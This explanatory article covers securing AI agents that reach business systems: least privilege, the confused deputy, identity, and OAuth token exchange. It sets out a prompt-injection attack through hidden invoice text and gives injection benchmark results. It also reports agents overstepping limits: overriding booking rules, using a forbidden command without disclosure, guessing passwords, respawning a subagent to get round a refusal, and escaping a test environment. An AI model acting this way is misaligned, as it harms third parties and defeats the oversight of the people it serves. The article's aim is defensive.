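# Securing AI agents with privileged access to business systems

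## AI agents in business systems and the basics of access control

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but an agent can also search a mailbox, update a customer record or pay a supplier. To do this, it needs access to the systems where a company keeps its records and money. Computer scientists worked out most of the ideas for controlling such access in the 1970s and 1980s, for machines that many people shared.

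Large companies are adopting agents quickly, though estimates vary widely. The most recent come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), for which the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The shares for individual functions were much lower, and the highest was 12%, in IT.

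The official UK figure is older and far smaller. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses in early 2025. It found that about 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about one business in ninety overall. Timing explains part of the gap. The UK's statistics office, ONS, put AI use at 35% of businesses with ten or more staff by June 2026, but its list of technologies did not include agents. The samples also differ. DSIT weighted its results to represent businesses of all sizes with five or more employees, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for billion-dollar organisations. Neither agent figure separates agents that can move money or change records from agents that only read and draft.

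Businesses use agents for processes of this kind. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) includes case studies on automating insurance claims and human resources work. In the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), one firm reported using AI for accounts payable and receivable, with human oversight.

### The parts of an agent

A company might use an agent to handle accounts payable, the work of paying vendors' invoices. The agent would read the shared mailbox where invoices arrive, look up vendor records and purchase orders, draft replies to vendors and submit payments.

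An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model has no connection of its own to a mailbox or a bank, so it acts on them through tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as searching email or issuing a payment. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. The model requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

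Memory is whatever the harness stores and later gives back to the model. It may cover only the current invoice, or it may include notes that last across tasks, such as a reminder that a certain vendor bills in euros. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that the agent's software uses to log in to other systems. OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), advises companies to keep the use of credentials outside the model's context. A model that never receives a password cannot repeat it in an email.

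A harness can run on an employee's laptop, on the company's servers or at an outside provider. It does not by itself isolate the agent from the host machine. OpenAI notes that this isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to tools and data through programs called MCP servers. An MCP server in front of the purchasing system would give the agent a list of tools, each described in ordinary language, and pass the agent's calls on to the system. The standard saves developers from writing a new connector for every pairing of agent and system. It also puts text written by whoever runs the server into the model's context, and Christodorescu and colleagues class the tool descriptions as instructions from an external source.

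### From the model's output to a database

Suppose a vendor, Harlow Paper, emails an invoice for £4,180. The agent has found the matching purchase order and the vendor's bank details, and the model now produces something like this:

```
{ "tool": "submit_payment",
  "vendor": "Harlow Paper",
  "invoice": "HP-2291",
  "purchase_order": "PO-7735",
  "amount": 4180.00,
  "bank_account": "...0417" }
```

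At this point the tool call is only text in a fixed format and has had no effect. The harness parses it, checks that the named tool exists and that the fields have the right form, and runs the tool's code. That code builds a request to the payment system's API (the interface through which other programs use it) and attaches a token, which is a digital credential that lets its holder use a system, usually for a limited time. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens into which language models divide text.

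The payment system now runs its own checks. It verifies the token, finds the account the token belongs to, and checks whether that account may create payments. It may also apply business rules, such as refusing to pay the same invoice number twice. If the request passes, the system opens a database transaction, adds a row to the payments table, changes the invoice's status from open to scheduled, and commits both changes together. Other systems that read the database can then see the payment, and the next payment run will send the money. The payment system returns a confirmation to the harness, which adds it to the model's context, and the loop continues.

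In this basic arrangement, the payment system receives a valid token and a well-formed request, but not the reason for the payment. The email, the purchase order and the model's reasoning all stay in the harness. As a result, a request that began with a forged invoice can look identical to one that began with a real invoice.

### An employee, a program and an agent with the same invoice

Companies already control how employees and conventional programs handle invoices, but agents work differently and may need additional controls. OpenAI compares how all three would process the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and vendor record, notices unusual details, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. A conventional program applies rules its developers fixed in advance and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence,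 chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing.

An employee, a conventional program and an AI agent would all reach the same result on a routine invoice. They differ in OpenAI's second case, where an invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit. An employee would recognise a new commitment and escalate it, while a conventional program would stop because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewal helps with its task and pay, in which case every system involved has permitted the payment even though nobody at the company agreed to the contract.

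This is an invented case from a company that sells agents, and it makes employees look more reliable than they are, since people pay bad invoices too. But it identifies a real gap, because logins have always permitted more than the job allows. Companies rely on judgement, training and the fear of dismissal to keep employees within the limits of the job, and they rely on conventional software to do only what someone wrote in the code. An agent is as flexible as an employee but not accountable in the same way, and it works as fast as software, so companies have to rely more on the permissions themselves.

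### The vocabulary of permissions

Much of the language for permissions goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. In present-day terms, a principal is a person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. A permission allows one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it.

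Authentication verifies who is making a request. Authorisation concerns what that principal may do. Saltzer and Schroeder used "authorisation" for the act of granting access, and engineers now also use it for the check a system makes when a request arrives. In the Harlow Paper payment, verifying the token was authentication, and looking up whether the account could create payments was authorisation. An authenticated agent can still request an action it is not authorised to take.

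A service account belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. It lets a program log in without a person present, and it allows the logs to identify that program's actions, provided that no other program shares the account. Scope is the set of actions and resources that a permission or token covers. If an agent uses a token whose scope is "read vendor records" to create a payment, the request will fail, even if the service account has permission to do both. Some systems also exchange a broad token for a narrower one before a particular call.

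Administrators usually grant permissions through roles or rules rather than one at a time. Under role-based access control (RBAC), they define roles, attach permissions to each, and assign principals to them. Everyone in the role "payments clerk" can create payments, and a clerk who moves to marketing loses the role and its permissions. Under attribute-based access control (ABAC), the system evaluates a rule at the time of the request, using facts about the principal, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Such a rule might let a clerk approve an invoice only if it belongs to the clerk's own department, comes to less than £10,000 and arrives during working hours. Many companies use both, because RBAC is easier to review, since an auditor can see who holds which role, while ABAC can draw finer distinctions but the combined effect of its rules is harder to predict.

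In these terms, the accounts-payable agent is a principal with one service account. Its access on the day the company first switches it on looks like this:

| Tool | What the agent uses it for | What the service account may do |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | Reading invoices and vendors' messages | Read every message and attachment in the shared mailbox |
| `get_vendor` | Looking up a vendor's contact and bank details | Read and edit every vendor record |
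| `get_purchase_order` | Matching an invoice to an order | Read every purchase order |
| `draft_reply` | Preparing an answer for a clerk to send | Create drafts and send mail from the shared mailbox |
| `submit_payment` | Paying an invoice | Create payments of any amount to any bank account |

In two rows, the account can do more than the tool. The `get_vendor` tool only looks up records, but its account can also edit them. The `draft_reply` tool only saves drafts, but its account can also send them. An administrator in a hurry could easily grant these extra permissions, perhaps by copying the role of the clerk who used to do the work. They become dangerous when someone steals the account's token or a developer later adds a tool that uses them.

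OpenAI suggests two measures for assessing a deployment like this one. Reach is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent, and the right-hand column lists most of these. Blast radius is the harm the agent could still do after all enforced controls have acted. The company using the agent has not yet added any controls beyond the permissions themselves, so the blast radius is about as wide as the reach and includes paying out any sum the payment system will release.

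People choose each of those permissions and will change them when the agent gets new work. DevSecOps is the practice of building security checks into the development, release and operation of software, rather than leaving them all to one review at the end. A team that works this way would test and review a change to permissions much as it does a change to code. With agents, it also has to test and review changes to prompts and tool descriptions. The people who do this work make up an AI DevSecOps function, whether or not they form one team.

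### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder reported that tests of a large number of general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to get information they had no right to access. Nobody had a complete method for building a large system without such flaws, so they offered eight design principles drawn from experience. Levchenko (2017) was still showing students the original page 42 years later in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

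Least privilege is the most important principle for agents. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. They also pointed out that investigators have fewer programs to audit when a privilege may have been misused.

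The accounts-payable agent breaks the rule in at least the two rows where its account permits more than its tool does. These excess permissions persist because they cause no harm in ordinary use. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point about design errors, noting that normal use does not reveal an unwanted access path because normal users do not try it.

An agent's job is also harder to define. The developer of a phone app chooses permissions for a fixed set of tasks, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent whose user asks it to comment on one issue in a software project and then to summarise that issue. The first request requires write access to a single comment box, while the second requires only read access. Nobody could have written either policy before the user typed the request. The accounts-payable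 agent is a milder case because its duties are stable, but it needs a different vendor record and payment for every invoice.

Three other principles from the 1975 list are relevant to agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate work, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. Complete mediation requires a check of authority for every access to every object, so designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that relies on the remembered result of an earlier check. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held apart, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access. The 1975 paper gives the bank safe-deposit box as an everyday example.

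Zero trust applies much of this thinking to whole company networks. Older networks tended to trust any machine inside the firewall. Zero trust designs assume that an attacker may already be inside, so every request must pass checks on who is making it and whether they are authorised. This includes requests from an agent running on the company's own servers.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits what a program can do, but it doesn't determine on whose behalf the program uses the privileges it needs. Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

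Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

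The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler had it for another purpose. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges induces to act for them.

The obvious fixes did not solve the problem. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output to SYSX, but somebody with proper access to that directory might want output there. It could have checked for the name of the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare let programs switch between two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

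His preferred remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. Each capability identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give the compiler, and could not make it write to that file just by naming it.

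The accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has authority to pay, and anyone who knows the shared mailbox's address can send it input. But the agent is harder to secure. The compiler's code fixed which output went to which file, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. The agent's model processes the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one body of text, and the resulting payment request doesn't show which of them prompted it.

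Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

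The same guidance contains a hypothetical scenario close to the accounts-payable case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not change or approve. Each step follows from the way the company granted access. The Australian Signals Directorate also describes a consequence that is absent from Hardy's story. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, and the company takes longer to discover the attack.

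## How an agent comes to take a harmful action

Prompt injection is only one way an accounts-payable agent could send money to the wrong place. An attacker might take over a tool the agent relies on, or steal the agent's token and use it to send requests directly. An employee might ask the agent for a payment the employee isn't authorised to make. Or the agent might make a mistake without anyone trying to mislead it. In all five cases the payment system receives a valid request, but stopping it requires different defences.

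The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, sort the risks by the kind of weakness involved. Their guidance of May 2026 has five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its work needs, or someone else uses its identity | A calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings, not only its user's |
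| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions too rarely, or does not separate one agent from another | A support agent keeps relying on an old decision to allow access |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structural | An error or attack spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent accepts another's invented output as true |
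| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component or decision caused an action | Several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong |

A single incident often belongs in several rows. For instance, a successful injection is a behaviour risk, but excessive privilege determines how much it harms the company.

### Instructions in content the agent reads

Suppose an attacker emails the shared mailbox an invoice that appears to come from Harlow Paper. The PDF looks ordinary to a clerk, but it also contains white-on-white text stating that Harlow has changed banks and that the accounts team has already approved the new account number. The agent calls `read_mail`, the harness puts the extracted text into the model's context, and the model writes a `submit_payment` call with the attacker's account in it. The attacker needed only the mailbox's address and did not have to break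 into any system.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in material the agent retrieves during its work. An attacker can also repeat it with little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), which reports the company's tests of a new model, notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

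Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program would insert it into its own command and run the result. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database determines what the command means before it handles the data.

A language model has no such separation. The company's instructions, the clerk's request and the attacker's PDF all reach it as one sequence of text, and it computes each piece of its output from the whole sequence. The harness can insert markers to show where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give more weight to the user's words. But the model learned this preference from examples, and no rule in the software enforces it, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that the training did not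 cover.

Invoices contain many instructions, such as to pay within 30 days, quote a reference or send queries to a new address. The agent has to act on some of these to do its job, so training the model to ignore every instruction in an email would not help. Whether a change of bank details is genuine depends on facts that are not in the email. Anthropic (2026), replying to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote that an agent has no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

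An injection may also take effect much later. Many agents save notes for future tasks, so the attacker's PDF could lead the agent to record that Harlow Paper has a new bank account. When a real invoice arrives weeks later, the agent relies on its note and pays the wrong account. Any filter on incoming mail examined the PDF long before, and Anthropic warns that the resulting action will look like normal reasoning from trusted information. An agent can also mislead itself without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference and later treating it as settled.

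### A compromised tool

Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context, so an attacker who controls a tool can inject instructions through its output. The tool also runs its own code, and Anthropic argues that existing guidance on software supply chains covers that code but not the injected text. Whoever runs a remotely hosted tool can also change it after a company has approved it.

Attackers have ways to get a malicious tool adopted. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. It adds that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which gives attackers a reason to write them.

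In the Five Eyes procurement scenario, an attacker gained the agent's access to contracts and payments by compromising one minor tool. The problem had grown since the company deployed the agent, because other agents had come to rely on its outputs and accepted its actions without checking them. Vetting the tool more carefully might have prevented the attack, but narrower permissions for the agent would have limited it whichever tool the attacker chose.

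In a second scenario, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that handles customer support tickets. The system checks the agent's access at start-up and then reuses the result, which violates the principle of complete mediation that every access should be checked. An attacker who compromises the component can therefore use sensitive account functions without a new check. Because the company has not separated this agent from those that handle billing and refunds, the attacker reaches those agents too.

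Both scenarios are hypothetical. Anthropic said in March 2026 that its list of threats to agents, including compromised tools, came from research and simulated attacks, not from observed incidents. It thought most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, and expected this to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable things.

### A stolen credential

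An attacker who steals the agent's token can call the payment system directly, bypassing the model's training against prompt injection and any limits that exist only in the harness. The accounts-payable agent has no tool for editing vendor records, but its service account can edit them. The attacker could use the token to change Harlow Paper's bank details in the database, and the agent would send the next genuine payment to the attacker.

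The Australian Signals Directorate attributes such thefts to keys that organisations protect poorly, share among several agents or never change. It says the thefts are hard to notice because detection software usually learns what normal behaviour looks like and flags departures from it, so a thief using a trusted identity may go unnoticed until something clearly abnormal happens.

### A user who exceeds their own rights

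In another Five Eyes scenario, an agent installs software patches and has write access across the company's file systems. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch to every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, and no part of the system checks whether this user is allowed to order the deletion.

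This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the AI agent as the deputy. It differs from injection because the insider's text really is an instruction from a user, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would carry it out. The same thing could happen in accounts payable without anyone meaning harm. A clerk who may enter invoices but not release payments could ask the agent to pay an urgent one, and the payment system would check the agent's rights instead of the clerk's.

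### Errors and unwanted shortcuts

An agent can also do harm when its instructions, tools and users are all genuine, as in OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that renews a subscription. Anthropic gave NIST three more examples. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only those that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either. An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. An agent barred from the human resources system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Each agent stays within its permissions and pursues the user's goal.

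On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant had made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day and classed the behaviour as specification gaming, which means achieving a stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It advised people to review what their agents do, particularly where other users may be affected, and told operators of online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly. The customer removed from the waiting list had no connection with the agent or its user, so only the gym's own system could have protected them.

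Anthropic has published some evidence on how often its models take such shortcuts. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that, in monitored internal use, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). In one case, the instructions prohibited a particular command for fetching web pages. The model reasoned that the rule made no sense for the page it was trying to fetch, used the command anyway and did not tell the user. In another, an early version of the model was logged out of a service and tried common passwords.

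Milder overreach was more common. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found that the model frequently did more than the user had asked, especially in coding. For example, when asked only to explain how a feature worked, it fixed a bug it noticed. Many programmers would welcome this, but an accounts-payable agent that corrects a vendor record without being asked has changed where money goes.

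The September card for Fable 5.1 describes a case that bears more directly on authority. A subagent (an agent started by another agent) refused a task, saying that a message from a fellow agent did not amount to the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent, having reasoned that an instruction in its opening prompt might pass for the user's own. Anthropic again put such behaviour below 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, an agent that processes 2,000 invoices a month with ten model calls each would produce 20,000 completions and up to two such incidents a month. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic's internal traffic differs from invoice processing and its monitoring can miss incidents.

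In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*).

### How often injection succeeds

Most published measurements concern prompt injection. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal. NIST published a technical article on testing agents for hijacking in January 2025, and a year later its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cited the article as demonstrating the risk. Developers have since published results broken down by environment, number of attempts and safeguards.

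The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. VentureBeat highlighted an example from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%.

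Gray Swan, an AI security company, worked with British and American government institutes and several model developers to build a benchmark that compares different developers' models. It holds public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models, and keeps the attacks that work on many of them for the benchmark. The version in Anthropic's July card had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering data theft, destruction of data, system compromise and unintended financial transactions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

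By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% within 15 attempts, the best non-Claude model scored 9.2%, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's score rose to 4.8%, so results from the two versions are not comparable. The ranking comes from one of the companies ranked, and the other companies' results are less certain because Gray Swan tested their models through public services that may include extra safeguards.

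A benchmark of this kind replays a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can try something new. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, get past defences against prompt injection. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason to distrust fixed benchmarks. Its September card also includes tests with an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic repeated the tests with prompt injection probes, which inspect each tool result and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it.

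| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Success without probes | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use through a graphical interface | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |

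A persistent, well-trained attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios against a model that scored 1.0% on the fixed benchmark. The probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. For a company that expects repeated attacks, the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds is more useful than the share of attempts that succeed.

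The coding results depend on which model answered the request. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possible hacking, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but customers get both models together, and the requests it answered were not a random sample because the classifier had let them through.

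The results for Opus 5 are a rough check on this explanation. The older attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios in July and 27 in September, when Anthropic included the handover to Opus 4.8 in the test. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no handover, stayed at 7 of 40. A safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have made the product easier to attack in another way, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

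None of these tests involved an accounts-payable agent. The nearest is probably the tool-use part of the fixed benchmark, where attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.0% within 15 attempts. The coding tests give some idea of how high that rate could rise, though Anthropic considers them deliberately generous to the attacker. A real attacker does not know the exact deployment, and every failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice. But a criminal can buy access to the same model and practise on an imitation of the invoice process before sending any email.

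Browser agents resisted attacks better when Anthropic combined the probes with a check on outgoing actions. In 110 browser environments with ten attempts each, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with both. But the attacks were originally generated against another model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well the combination would stop someone who developed attacks directly against Fable 5.1.

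### From a success rate to a loss

An attack success rate measures only how often attacks succeed. Reach (what is available to the agent) and blast radius (the harm still possible after enforced controls) describe what a successful attack could do. OpenAI adds the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

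OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot disclose sensitive records through a reply on its own. But it has already read the records and may have another way to send them out, so the approval reduces its maximum completed effect more than its reach. The accounts-payable agent can make payments without approval, so its maximum completed effect is as many payments as it can make, of any amount and to any account, before someone intervenes.

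A company can combine these ideas in a rough estimate of its expected monthly loss from injection:

```
runs per month
  × share of runs that carry an attack
  × chance that the model complies
  × chance that the other controls fail
  × loss per successful attack
```

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and one in 1,000 contains an injection. The model complies with 1% of the injections, no other controls exist to stop the resulting action, and a successful attack costs £20,000. The expected loss is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 1 × £20,000, or £400 a month. This is an average, and the company would actually lose £20,000 about once every four years.

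All of these inputs are invented, and changing them can greatly change the result. If the model complied as often as Fable 5.1 did with the stronger coding attacker, the estimate would be about £22,700 a month without probes and £5,100 with them. A control that stopped nine out of ten bad payments would divide any of these figures by ten. The share of invoices that carry an attack is the hardest input to estimate, because a company can only count the attacks it notices. The £20,000 loss is a guess about how much an attacker would try to take, but the company can cap it by limiting what the agent can complete.

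The estimate also assumes that the model and the other controls fail independently. If one of those controls is a language model reading the same PDF, text that misleads the first model may well mislead the second, and multiplying their failure probabilities will understate the risk.

An attack with a 1% chance of success may not be safe to ignore if it can be repeated. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the actual chance may differ.

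The published tests suggest that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Against Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface, an attacker had a 17.8% chance of success with one attempt and a 78.6% chance of at least one success within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. The July card for Opus 5 has a starker example. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, and all of them fell in one of the 14 scenarios. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about nine scenarios. The 0.54% average would therefore greatly understate the danger to a company whose invoice process resembled the weak scenario, and overstate it for a company whose process resembled the other 13.

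Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. An attack that works on one company's agent may also work on every agent built with the same model and a similar harness, so many companies could suffer losses at the same time.

### Old risks or new ones

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. One side holds that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit, as in Cosgrove's (2026) TechRadar opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. Much of the evidence supports this view. Criminals stole credentials long before agents existed, and Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. The damage from the patching agent or the procurement agent depends on permissions that people granted. The Five Eyes agencies therefore advise companies to manage agents within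 their existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline.

In its January 2026 request, NIST acknowledged that agents share some risks with other software, such as flawed authentication, and asked about the risks that come from having a model inside the system. It named three: hostile data, including injected instructions; backdoors planted in a model; and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has compromised.

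In its reply, Anthropic made the strongest case that the last of these is new. It argued that NIST's existing frameworks assume harm comes from an outside attacker or from someone deliberately misusing the system. NIST's guide to incident response defines an incident partly as something done "without lawful authority", and all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. An agent that works out salaries from documents it is allowed to read fits neither the definition nor the examples. Anthropic somewhat overstates the gap, since NIST's own request had already listed uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective, but the request only named that risk and did not tell companies how to detect it.

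Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, published by NIST as AI 800-5, found wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel security threats. Respondents agreed just as widely that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. The first finding should be given less weight because NIST had asked specifically about unique threats and set the shared ones aside. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a separate review of the filings, found the same combination of views. Respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks, yet respondents also treated agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots.

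These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest. Most of the damage an agent can do comes from access it inherits, and the established remedies for excessive access still work. But a stranger's email, or the agent's own reading of an ambiguous request, can now be enough to trigger that damage. To deal with stolen tokens, a company needs few controls beyond those it should already have. Injection calls for established controls that work even when nobody can tell which text prompted a request. Conventional security helps least when an agent takes an unwanted shortcut, because its detection tools are designed to detect intruders, and there was no intruder in the gym incident.

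## Agent identity and delegated authority

A company can let an accounts-payable agent log in as an employee, let it share a service account with other programs, or give it an identity of its own and record which employee it is acting for. The choice determines whether the payment system can distinguish the agent's payments from a clerk's, and whether an administrator can shut off the agent without stopping other work.

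### Three ways for an agent to log in

If Owen, a clerk who may release payments, lets the agent use his login, the payment system identifies the agent as Owen. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this impersonation: within the rights the token covers, a recipient can't distinguish the agent from the person. A company can still restrict such a token to certain actions or a short time. But the payment system can't apply a stricter rule to the agent than to Owen, and its log will attribute the agent's mistakes to him. If the agent has his password, changing it locks out both of them.

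With a shared service account, an agent appears in the payment system under a name such as "finance-automation", which a reporting script and an old import tool might also use. The account needs every permission that any of the three programs needs, so each program gets all of them. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets among several agents erases accountability and makes revocation slow and incomplete. Disabling the account stops all three programs, and an administrator who changes the password has to find every copy of it.

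The accounts-payable agent has its own service account, so it no longer shares one. But the payment system can't identify the clerk who requested a payment, so the agent can still become a confused deputy, making payments that the clerk isn't authorized to make.

Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token also names the person it represents. The payment system can then check both.

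| Arrangement | What the payment system sees | What it can check | What an administrator can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Owen's login | Owen | Owen's permissions | Owen's session or password, which may lock him out too |
| The agent shares a service account | The account | The combined permissions of every program using it | The account, which stops all of those programs |
| The agent has its own identity and acts for Owen | Owen and the agent | Both sets of permissions and the token's scope | The agent's access, or only its authority to act for Owen |

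Many companies never clearly choose whose authority an agent acts under. Microsoft describes teams that cannot say whether an agent uses its own identity, a user's delegated permissions or a mix of both. Investigations then stall because the logs record which tool ran but not who authorised it. Microsoft sells identity products and gives no figures for how often this happens, but the problem follows from what each arrangement records.

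### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a system without sharing a password. The program instead receives a token from an authorisation server, which is often part of the company's login system. Jones and colleagues wrote an extension to OAuth 2.0, RFC 8693, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The extension lets a program exchange tokens it already holds for a new one suited to a particular system.

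Suppose Owen logs in and asks the agent to pay Harlow Paper's invoice. His login produces a token with these contents, or claims:

```
{ "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "owen@example.com",
  "scope": "vendors:read orders:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "may_act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ap-agent" } }
```

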